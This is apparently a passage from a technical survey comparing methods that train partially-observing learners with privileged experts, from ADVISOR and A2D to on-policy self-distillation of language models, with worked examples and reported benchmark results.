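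For an expert who always picks the same action in a given state, the weight $w$ is the auxiliary policy's probability for that action, raised to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$ in the two-door problem, the weight before any sound is $0.5^4$, or 0.06, so the learner is almost free to learn from rewards that it should listen. After two agreeing sounds, the auxiliary policy gives the likelier door a probability of 0.970. If the prize is there, the weight is 0.88, and training mostly imitates the expert, who opens the door, although the best policy would wait until one door leads by three sounds.

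The weight measures how predictable the expert is, not how bad a wrong prediction would be. A larger $\alpha$ helps. With $\alpha = 100$, the weight is 0.05 at a lead of two and 0.58 at a lead of three. But a developer would have to find this value by experiment.

Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. In two versions of the darkened lava maze with a light switch, the best ADVISOR variants scored 0.77 and 0.80 out of 1, while no other method scored above 0.04. They also tested two navigation tasks in realistic simulated buildings. The table gives success rates after a tenth of the training and at the end.

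| | Reach a point, 10% | Reach a point, end | Find an object, 10% | Find an object, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 35.5% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture of both | 56.7% | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR learned faster on both tasks, but reinforcement learning alone ended slightly ahead at finding objects.

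### Agreement with the expert as an extra reward

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps it exploring. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, replace this bonus with a penalty for differing from the expert:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha\, D(\pi^E(s_t), \pi(h_t)) \big)\Big].$$

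Here $D$ measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Training raises $\alpha$ when the average difference is above a chosen target and lowers $\alpha$ when it is below.

ADVISOR's imitation loss concerns only the present step, whereas this penalty is part of the learner's total reward, so the learner also has a reason to reach situations where it can agree with the expert later. In one test task, a car must reach a green flag at one end of a track, and it can learn which end only near a blue flag. The expert drives straight to the green flag. A learner that first visits the blue flag may disagree with the expert on the way there, but it can agree for the rest of the drive.

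In the two-door problem, the episode ends as soon as the learner uses its information, so there are no later steps on which it could agree with the expert. If $D$ is total variation distance, every listen adds the full penalty $\alpha$, while opening a door adds it only if the door is wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner does best to open at a lead of two instead of three. The best policy for the original problem differs from the expert on 81% of its steps, so a much lower target would push the learner away from that policy. Nguyen and colleagues choose the target by trying several values on each task.

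On six robotics and navigation tasks, with four runs each, their method roughly matched a version of ADVISOR on three and did considerably better on the other three. They also tried both methods on a real robot arm that had to find out which of two identical-looking blocks would move. Their method succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and ADVISOR in 6, but they expect the gap to shrink with more attempts.

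Guidance can also hurt performance. In another task, a robot finger has to find the larger of two bumps, and the expert goes straight to it. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty of 100 for staying on the larger bump without having visited the smaller one. With this penalty, plain SAC outperformed both guided methods.

### Guidance that follows the learner's uncertainty

Haklidir's driving study tested whether a learner benefits from more guidance when it is uncertain. The strength of the guidance depended on how much the five networks described earlier disagreed. The networks soon agreed, even with half the nearby cars hidden, so guidance stayed above its minimum for only about 2,800 of the 50,000 training steps.

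| Guidance with half the cars hidden | Average return over three runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily decreasing | 116.5 | 103.3 |
| Constant, strong | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| Constant, weak | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Adaptive | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| None | 75.2 | 61.7 |

With a quarter of the cars hidden, adaptive guidance did better than constant guidance, averaging 126.6 compared with 117.0 for strong guidance and 121.7 for weak. But the results for adaptive and strong guidance each come from a single run, and Haklidir tried the decreasing schedule only at the hardest level. The study is therefore not good evidence that adapting to uncertainty beats a fixed schedule.

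Haklidir suggests training the networks to predict the full state, including hidden cars, but did not test this. It may not be enough, because disagreement between networks mainly reflects a shortage of data. Given plenty of data, five networks at the two doors would all assign a probability of 0.5 to the prize being on the left, so there would be no disagreement even though the prize could be behind either door. ADVISOR avoids this problem because it compares a prediction with what the expert does.

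### Training the expert for the learner's benefit

In the methods above, the expert's policy doesn't depend on how well the learner can copy it. The experts trained with motor noise in the previous section are easier to copy, but only as a side effect. In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) train the expert directly to maximize the reward that its copy earns.

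Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be an expert with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A copy with belief $b$ again follows the expert's average behavior,

$$\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid b) = \sum_s b(s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The aim is to choose $\theta$ so that $\hat\pi_\theta$ earns as much as possible. This is hard to do exactly, because changing $\theta$ also changes the learner's later actions and the beliefs it reaches. Warrington and colleagues therefore improve only the present action and assume that the current learner $\pi$ takes over afterwards. With $Q^\pi(b,a)$ as the learner's value for action $a$, the gradient is

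$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_b\Big[\sum_a \hat\pi_\theta(a \mid b)\, Q^\pi(b,a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_b\Big[\sum_s b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(b,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big].$$

The expert still chooses its action from the true state $s$, but $Q^\pi(b,a)$ values that action by the return the learner can expect given its belief $b$. Before the first sound at the two doors, opening the left door has a value of −45, even when the expert knows that the prize is there, while listening has a value of 5.16 if the learner acts well afterwards. The expert therefore learns to listen even though it already knows where the prize is, and the learner can copy this.

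Adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D) alternates between improving the expert and having the learner copy it. With exact updates and sufficiently flexible policies, it provably converges to the best policy available to the learner. Like distillation, A2D has the practical advantage that reinforcement learning never has to work from images.

Warrington and colleagues tested A2D on two small grid worlds with 20 runs each. The learner loses 2 points for every action, gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, the learner can't see a weak patch of ice. In Tiger Door, it can detour to a button that reveals the goal.

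| | Expert with full information | Copy of that expert | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

A2D matched the reward of the best possible learner on both, using about as many interactions as reinforcement learning needed with the full state. Reinforcement learning from images found no good policy in that many interactions. In a driving simulation, a child ran out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. An expert that knows whether the child is there slows down only when necessary, so a learner that copies it approaches too fast and brakes too late. A2D learned more slowly than that learner but avoided collisions.

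A2D's weak point is its estimate of $Q^\pi(b,a)$. This value is hard to learn accurately, so A2D estimates it partly from the rewards in actual runs. Each run takes place in one particular state, and its rewards reflect that state rather than the learner's belief. In the two-door example, opening the prize door always returns 10, more than the 5.16 for listening, so an expert trained on these returns would go back to opening the door immediately. Warrington and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it small in most environments. They reduce it by relying more on a critic's estimates of later rewards. That would not help in the two-door example, because the reward for opening a door comes immediately.

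### Keeping the expert within the learner's reach

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, also train both policies together, but they repeatedly pull the expert back to the learner. Each round of Guided Policy Optimization (GPO) has four steps:

1. The expert, which they call the guider, acts and collects data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the expert, using the full state.
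3. The learner copies the improved expert.
4. The expert's policy is reset to match the learner's.

Suppose a learner must choose left or right without any information. Left is correct half the time and pays 2 when it is correct, while right is correct the other half and pays 1. A fully trained expert always chooses correctly, so a learner that copies it chooses each side half the time and earns 0.75 on average. Always choosing left would earn 1. In GPO, the expert starts each round with the learner's policy and changes it only a little. Because choosing correctly pays more when left is correct, the expert's probability of choosing left rises more in that state than it falls in the other. Its average probability of choosing left therefore rises in every round.

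The step size $\eta$ must be small. Suppose that in the two-door problem, each round multiplies the expert's probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Before rescaling, the factor for opening the left door is $e^{10\eta}$ if the prize is there and $e^{-100\eta}$ if it isn't. The factor for listening is $e^{5.16\eta}$ in both states. With $\eta = 0.01$, the factors average 0.74 for opening left and 1.05 for listening, so the learner moves toward listening. With $\eta = 0.2$, they average 3.69 and 2.81, so the learner moves toward opening a door without knowing where the prize is.

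This seems to contradict a theorem by Li and colleagues, which shows that the learner's update is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning step for any step size. But the proof and the practical algorithm differ in how the learner copies the expert. In the proof, the learner minimizes the KL divergence from itself to the expert, which averages the logarithms of the expert's probabilities. The exponents 10 and −100 then average to −45, as they should. In the practical algorithm, the learner minimizes the divergence in the other direction, as in ordinary imitation, which averages the probabilities. The two ways of copying give nearly the same result when the steps are small.

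In practice, GPO limits how far the expert can move from the learner instead of resetting it completely. It also trains the learner directly with some reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that could not sense their own joint velocities and received noisy observations, with ten runs per setting. The best version of GPO generally did better than PPO with a critic that sees the state. Methods that relied on an expert trained beforehand did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. In these tests, ADVISOR stopped imitating the expert and became ordinary PPO.

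GPO also did best on most of 15 memory games, though with only three runs each. It did worse than PPO on a hard game that requires remembering many past observations. Letting the expert get further ahead of the learner helped on easy versions of the games but hurt on hard ones, where the learner could not remember enough to match the expert.

### Inferring rewards instead of copying actions

All of these methods need a reward signal. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching people, without rewards. People judge ripeness partly by touch, which the robot lacks. When the robot is unsure whether a fruit is ripe, it should turn it around to see all sides, but nobody demonstrates this.

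Their method has the learner infer what the expert wants and then plan for itself. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$, and that the hidden context $c$ affects how the world responds but not the reward. Starting from a prior $p(\omega)$, it updates on the demonstrations:

$$p(\omega \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto p(\omega) \prod_t \frac{e^{Q^*(s_t, a_t, c;\, \omega)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s_t, a, c;\, \omega)/\alpha}}.$$

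The fraction is the probability that an expert who knows $c$ and usually prefers more valuable actions would choose $a_t$. Since the recordings don't contain the context, the method also has to infer it from each recording.

Demonstrations at the two doors show that the expert prefers the prize to the danger, but not how bad the danger is or what the reward for listening is. The developer therefore has to supply the highest and lowest possible rewards, a list of situations in which exploration is possible, and a prior for the reward in those situations. Vuorio and colleagues express the reward in those situations as a fraction $k$ of the highest reward. With a highest reward of 10, the true reward of −1 for listening corresponds to $k = -0.1$. The learner then plans with its belief about the context, using the inferred rewards and the mean of $k$.

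These assumptions don't have to be exact. At the two doors, waiting for a lead of three is the best policy for any listening penalty between 0.34 and 1.75 points. If the developer assumes a higher penalty, the learner opens a door too soon, and if the developer assumes a lower one, it listens too long. The learner would also open too soon, at a lead of two, if the developer assumed −10 instead of −100 for the danger.

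In their version of the two-door problem, Vuorio and colleagues found that the learner listened more as $k$ increased and never opened a door when $k$ was 1. In a larger maze with image observations, several middle values of $k$ led to about as much reward as a hand-written reward function. Without the prior, the learner started by choosing a door at random. In these tests, the learner had the correct formula for updating its belief and a complete list of exploratory situations, neither of which a developer would usually have.

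### Experts for language-model agents

Language-model agents read text and choose actions, often without seeing everything that matters to the task. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) give the expert the hidden part of the task during training. This includes the locations of objects in a simulated household, the product the agent should find in an online shop, and the correct program in a coding task.

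The learner attempts a task. The expert, another language model, then reads the failed attempts and writes better reasoning and actions for individual steps. The learner trains on these corrections and tries again. If the task is to heat a mug, sending the learner straight to the mug teaches it little about finding mugs in other households. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore instruct the expert to use the hidden information without revealing it, for example by suggesting places where people usually keep mugs.

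They express the trade-off as a bound on the learner's average reward per step:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\varepsilon + \gamma_N).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between the expert's action probabilities and those of the best policy without the hidden information, $H$ measures how much reward the learner loses in recovering from a mistake, and $\gamma_N$ is the training error left after $N$ rounds. An expert that uses more hidden information may get more reward itself, but it also increases $\varepsilon$.

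The household experiments varied how freely the expert used its hidden information. The success rate was 73.1% when it used very little, 91% when it used a moderate amount and 5.2% when it used the most. The main experiments used two models from 2024, GPT-4o as the expert and the much smaller Llama 3 8B as the learner. One round of corrections raised the learner's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks from 65.7% to 91.0%. The rate was 83.6% after the second round and 91.8% after the third. GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7% without the hidden information. The learner also improved from 29.4% to 61.8% in the shop and from 60.3% to 71.8% in coding. A copy of the learner that saw the hidden information could also serve as the expert, as the next section describes.

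As in A2D, the expert has to recommend actions that make sense for someone who knows less. But A2D uses rewards to find such actions, while here the expert relies on its instructions and its own judgment of what the learner knows. If it misjudges this, it may never suggest the step that would reveal the missing information.

### Requirements, guarantees and failures

| Method | Required access | Guarantee | Known failure |
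|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR | Rewards and an expert that labels the learner's situations | None for the final policy | Imitates a predictable expert even where rare mistakes are very costly |
| Expert guidance in SAC | Rewards and an expert that labels the learner's situations | None for the final policy | Can do worse than plain SAC if the expert's behavior is harmful for the learner |
| Guidance based on network disagreement | Rewards and the true state during training | None | Guidance fades early because the networks do not notice hidden objects |
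| A2D | Rewards, the true state and a trainable expert | Reaches the learner's best policy if updates are exact | Returns from actual runs can favor actions that depend on hidden information |
| GPO | Rewards and the true state; no expert needed beforehand | Matches a standard reinforcement learning step if updates are exact | The expert moves too far ahead of a learner with a weak memory |
| Bayesian reward inference | Demonstrations, a simulator, reward limits and a prior on the cost of exploration; no rewards | Best policy under the assumed prior if inference and planning are exact | A wrong prior causes too little or too much exploration |
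| Corrections for language-model agents | An expert model that sees the hidden state and can correct the learner's attempts | Limits the shortfall from the expert, depending on how closely the learner can follow | Fails when the expert relies too heavily on hidden information |

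## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, the expert that corrects a language model is a copy of the same model with extra information. The learner (the "student" in the papers) attempts a problem, and the copy (the "teacher"), which has also seen a solution or an error message, scores every token of the attempt. This needs no larger model, and it gives feedback on each token instead of a single judgment on the whole attempt. But the copy scores each token using information that the learner won't have when it works alone.

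### One training step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a version for mathematics called OPSD. Each training step has four parts:

1. The learner reads a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y$ of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The expert reads the problem, a reference solution $r$ and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It goes through the learner's attempt and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
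3. The loss measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the expert's.
4. Training adjusts the learner to reduce the loss, while the expert keeps the model's original weights.

Let $q_n(v)$ be the expert's probability for token $v$ at position $n$, given $x$, $r$ and the attempt so far, and $p_n(v)$ the learner's probability, given only $x$ and the attempt so far. The loss is the average KL divergence along the attempt:

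$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} \sum_{v} q_n(v) \ln \frac{q_n(v)}{p_n(v)}\Big].$$

Training raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the expert than under the learner, and lowers the probability of the others. This is on-policy imitation, like DAgger, but the label for each step is a distribution over tokens instead of one action.

The method also assigns credit explicitly. In a variant that Zhao and colleagues tested, each token $y_n$ that the learner wrote gets its own advantage, $A_n = \ln q_n(y_n) - \ln p_n(y_n)$, where $q_n$ is the expert's distribution and $p_n$ is the learner's. If the learner gave "wait" a probability of 0.2 and the expert gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.3. Matching the full distributions worked slightly better than using these advantages.

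The usual alternative is reinforcement learning on final answers, most often with an algorithm called GRPO. The learner makes several attempts at a problem, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. This is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, each token in those two gets +1.73 and each token in the others gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the problem.

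### What the token scores measure

The token scores would be sound if the expert were ideal in a particular sense. Suppose it wrote each full answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is a constant. Adding up over all the ways an attempt could continue gives

$$A_n = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid y_{\le n}\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid y_{<n}\big].$$

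A token then receives credit exactly when it makes a correct answer more likely. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that copying this ideal expert moves the learner in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the final answer.

The actual expert has merely read one solution. If its probabilities are consistent with the learner's, Bayes' rule gives a different result:

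$$A_n = \ln \frac{\Pr(r \mid x, y_{\le n})}{\Pr(r \mid x, y_{<n})}.$$

Now a token gets credit when it makes this reference more likely. A correct method that the reference doesn't use can lose credit, and so can a pause to check a step. Adhinarta and colleagues compared the training directions of two self-distillation methods with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. On Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, both methods' directions were less aligned with that direction than GRPO's was, and they often pointed away from it.

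### Variants

Hübotter and colleagues (2026) designed SDPO for tasks such as coding, where a program can run the learner's attempt. The expert sees the error messages and, if one exists, a successful attempt at the same problem. The expert's weights slowly follow the learner's instead of staying fixed, according to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026). SDPO also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which encourages the learner to settle on one of the expert's options instead of covering them all.

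In SDFT (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), the expert sees a demonstration, and the method aims to teach new skills and facts without erasing old ones. Penaloza and colleagues (2026) work with agents that act over several turns, and transfer only actions. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of Penaloza and colleagues' method. One trains the expert and the learner together, and the other uses reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty, similar to the guided version of SAC in the previous section.

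### Gains over reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over twelve attempts per problem.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
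| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD clearly did better on the smallest model. On the other two, it led by less than one point, and only when we compare each method's best checkpoint.

The saving in tokens is much larger. OPSD used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. On the smallest model, more than half of GRPO's batches soon gave no training signal, because all the attempts at a problem had the same outcome. Computation doesn't fall in proportion to tokens, however. Robert and Qader cite a comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model in which a step of OPSD took 20.6 seconds and a step of GRPO 11.2, so OPSD's advantage comes from needing fewer steps.

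SDPO's reported gain in coding was larger, with a score of 48.8% on LiveCodeBench compared with 41.2% for GRPO. But Adhinarta and colleagues point out that the model was tested on the same problems it had trained on, with only some of the test cases held back. They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing, using three models and four runs each. On the new problems, GRPO improved accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. On the training problems, SDPO improved accuracy by 17 to 18 points even on unseen test cases, so the models had learned solutions to those problems but not how to solve others.

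They found a similar pattern in science questions and tool use. Models trained with SDPO and GRPO did about equally well in the field they were trained on. But after training in any of the four sciences, SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other fields by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

### How much a few points mean

Each of the three competition benchmarks has 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 points. Averaging over 12 or 16 attempts reduces the luck in single answers, but it doesn't make up for having few problems or measure how much results vary between training runs. Before the papers' own training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averages 61.8, 62.6 and 63.5 in three of the papers discussed here. That 1.7-point spread, which is partly due to different sampling settings, is as large as many of the reported gains.

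Robert and Qader list two further problems. Some models have seen AIME 2024 problems in training and can complete the problem statements from memory. Even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo models, so a gain on Qwen may be weak evidence that the method works. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters.

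### Losses in thinking models

A thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, trying approaches, checking steps and correcting itself. Zhao and colleagues tested their models with thinking switched on, but during training only the expert was in thinking mode and the learner answered directly. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, let the learner think during training too. The expert saw the full reference solution, and all five models scored lower on the same three benchmarks after training.

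| Model | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −6.4 (−9.5 to −3.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −5.7 (−8.8 to −2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −5.8 (−9.0 to −2.8) |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −3.7 (−6.5 to −1.0) |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −0.8 (−2.8 to 1.1) |

The drop for the smallest model is 17% of its original score. The result for OLMo is compatible with no change.

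Several comparisons suggest that the expert's extra information causes the drop in scores. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers instead, its score stayed at 59.0. When the smallest model learned from the 8-billion-parameter model without any reference, its score rose from 37.2 to 39.2, but with the reference in the expert's prompt it fell to 35.0. Both of those runs limited training attempts to 4,096 tokens, so short attempts alone can't explain the drop. An expert that saw only the final answer lowered scores less than one that saw the whole solution, but two amounts of information are too few to show the shape of the relationship.

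The loss also depends on how long the model may think. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. They did worse at 32,000 tokens and above, where the originals made good use of the extra length. The informed expert wrote short answers and still solved many problems because it knew the solutions, but the learner copied this brevity without having the solutions.

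### Does the expert discourage checking?

Kaur and colleagues propose that an expert that has read the solution doesn't need to check or backtrack, just as the expert at the two doors never needs to listen. It therefore gives low scores to the words that begin a check, and the learner stops writing them.

Part of the evidence concerns forks, positions where even the expert's most likely token has a probability below 0.25. Showing the expert a full solution lowered the typical share of forks in thinking attempts from 8.3% to 3.5%. In a model that doesn't think before answering, the share stayed near 6%. The expert also scored the same attempts with and without the reference in its prompt. In an attempt that reached the right answer, the informed expert gave one "but" an advantage of −12.70, meaning it assigned the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the learner did. That is a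 selected example, but the trained models changed in the same direction. After learning from the larger model, the smallest one wrote "wait" 3.79 times per thousand tokens if the expert had no reference and 2.54 times if it had one.

The change is less striking across the five self-distilled models. Words that signal backtracking fell from 124 to 101 per answer, but mainly because the answers were shorter. Per thousand tokens, they fell only from 6.45 to 6.29, while words that signal checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established that these changes cause the loss of accuracy.

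Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, give a reason to doubt that the low scores are enough to harm the model. They trained the smallest Qwen3 model on either direct answers or thinking attempts, with the same problems and references. Training on direct answers improved the model and training on thinking attempts harmed it, yet the expert gave words such as "wait" lower probabilities in both cases. When they removed or reduced the loss at those words, the trained model used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. They tried this only with direct answers, where training had done no harm, so the same change might still protect a model that trains on its thinking.

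They also found a broader fault in the scores. When the expert had read a complete chain of reasoning, it gave better scores to correct direct answers than to incorrect ones, but among thinking attempts it gave better scores to the incorrect ones. A learner that follows such scores could get worse even if it kept all its habits of checking.

### The recovery experiment

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni measured how much the reference helps the expert at different points in an attempt. They took attempts that the learner had made early in OPSD training, 200 for each condition, and cut them off after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their length. The original model then continued each shortened attempt four times, writing up to 2,048 new tokens each time. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended with the correct answer, grouped by what the model could read besides the problem.

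| Extra information | Failed attempt, 1.7B | Failed attempt, 4B | Correct attempt, 1.7B | Correct attempt, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reference solution | 77 | 67 | 99 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Reference without the answer | 59 | 57 | 95 | 95 |
| Another problem's reference | 32 | 37 | 91 | 93 |
| Empty reference section | 37 | 41 | 94 | 96 |
| None (the learner's own prompt) | 37 | 50 | 95 | 97 |

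On attempts that had been going well, the informed expert has almost no advantage, at 99% compared with 95% for the smaller model. On failed attempts, the expert recovers in 77% of cases and the learner in 37%. This larger gap comes from the reference solution, since an empty section or another problem's solution doesn't help. The expert's advantage is therefore largest where the learner can't reproduce its behavior. By the averaging result described earlier, the learner can only copy the expert's average behavior over the solutions that are plausible given what it can see.

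Nothing is strictly hidden in these tasks, because the problem determines its solution. Hossain and colleagues note that a capable enough learner could work out what the reference contains. The gap between expert and learner therefore reflects what the learner can't yet derive, and it should shrink as models improve. The expert's advantage on failed attempts was 40 points with the smaller model and 17 with the larger one. Part of that drop came from the expert's prompt, which lowered the larger model's recovery from 50% to 41% when the reference section was left empty. Compared with that 41% baseline, the reference added 26 points.

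During training, about six in seven of the smaller model's failed attempts reached the limit of 1,024 tokens without an answer, so in some of the recoveries the model finished an incomplete attempt rather than corrected an error.

### Training only on verified attempts

About 70% of the attempts in OPSD training don't reach a verified answer, so most of the expert's scores apply where the learner is least able to follow them. OASIS, a method from Hossain and colleagues, avoids this. The learner makes eight attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the expert scores only the shortest correct attempt. If no attempt is correct, training usually skips the problem. The expert is given another of the learner's own attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. The loss stays the same. The table gives average gains in points on the three benchmarks.

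| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| OPSD | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

OPSD's gain nearly disappears in the largest model, while OASIS's gain holds steady. But OASIS gives up most of OPSD's original advantage because it generates many more tokens, 43.5 million for the smallest model compared with OPSD's 2.76 million. OASIS does not, however, require the developer to collect written solutions.

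The size trend is less certain than it looks in the table. In a second comparison by Hossain and colleagues, which lists OPSD runs with four times as many training problems, the 8-billion model averages 64.8 with OPSD and 65.8 with OASIS, and the two methods are level at 4 billion. In Zhao and colleagues' original results, the best-checkpoint gain falls from 6.3 points to 2.4 and then rises to 3.0 as model size increases. Larger models may be able to benefit from OPSD but need more training.

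It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from verification. When the expert scored the longest correct attempt instead of the shortest, the smallest model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.2% to 52.3%, slightly below OPSD's 53.9%. Choosing short, finished attempts may matter as much as choosing correct ones. Robert and Qader cite a study by Armandpour and colleagues that reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that distillation helps mainly on wrong attempts and that the expert's scores are mostly noise when the learner is on the right track. Nobody has yet tested both claims in the same setup.

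### Does it matter what the expert has read?

If a failed attempt can replace the reference solution, the learner may not be learning from the solution. Ichihara and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by showing the expert a solution to a different problem and telling it that the problem was different. The smallest model, trained and tested in nearly the same way as in Zhao and colleagues' work, averaged 41.2% with other problems' solutions and 40.5% with the right ones, up from 36.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model, with thinking off throughout, averaged 41.4% with other problems' solutions and 31.1% with the right ones, up from 20.4%.

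They then varied the expert's reading for the 4-billion model, also with thinking off. The table averages the three benchmarks.

| What the expert reads besides the problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 18.7% |
| The problem's own solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to various other problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| The same solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
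| A long-winded version of the same solution | 26.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The problem's final answer only | 15.3% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

Showing the expert a single flawed solution to an unrelated problem worked better than showing it the correct solution to the problem at hand. The learner seems to pick up a way of writing mathematics that the expert adopts when shown a substantial example. But each row comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

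The last row needs another explanation, because an expert that reads nothing extra should start out almost identical to the learner and leave it unchanged, yet training nearly destroyed the model. One possible cause is a cap in the loss. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that style words, such as connectives, produced much larger gaps between expert and learner than mathematical tokens did, so they limited the contribution of each possible token to 0.05. Ichihara and colleagues kept this cap, as did Hossain and colleagues, who prove that it reverses the direct push on exactly those tokens that the expert favors most strongly over the learner. They found at least one such token at about 30% of positions.

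A learner can get a lower capped loss by being overconfident than by matching the expert. Suppose the expert gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. A learner that does the same has a loss of 0. If the learner instead gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the first token contributes $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.99) = -0.34$, and the second token's contribution of 1.96 is capped at 0.05, so the total is −0.29. Whether this caused the collapse is untested. It can't be the general cause of the losses in thinking models, since Kaur and colleagues used a different measure of divergence.

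Zhang and colleagues' September study is larger and more careful about chance. They wrote six versions of the reference for each problem, from the bare answer to a complete chain of reasoning, and tested on 384 problems, with several training runs for the main comparisons. The expert was in thinking mode and the learner answered directly during training. The smallest Qwen3 model gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with a wrong answer, 2.4 with the right answer, 3.1 with a polished solution and 2.4 with the complete reasoning. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference is suggestive, but it isn't statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

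Most of that gain must therefore come from the difference in mode. The expert scores direct answers in thinking mode, and the learner uses the same weights when it later thinks. Hossain and colleagues found the same imbalance in the scores. In the smallest model, the thinking-mode prompt accounted for 55% of the gap between expert and learner, while the content of the reference accounted for 30%. In October, Adhinarta and colleagues also concluded that OPSD mainly transfers thinking-mode behavior.

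Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the right solution with an unrelated one, taken from another problem along with its answer, lowered scores by about 2 points, while Ichihara and colleagues found no drop. For the smallest model the conflict is mild, because a 2-point difference would be hard to detect with 90 test problems and one run per condition. The 10-point advantage of unrelated solutions in the 8-billion-parameter model is harder to dismiss. Knowing the answer may make an expert worse at showing how to find it, which would explain the advantage, but the result needs to be replicated.

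The content did matter for SmolLM3, a model from another family. After 50 steps, the version given complete reasoning scored 2 points higher than the version given no reference. After 100 steps, all versions scored below the untrained model, though the one given complete reasoning had fallen least.

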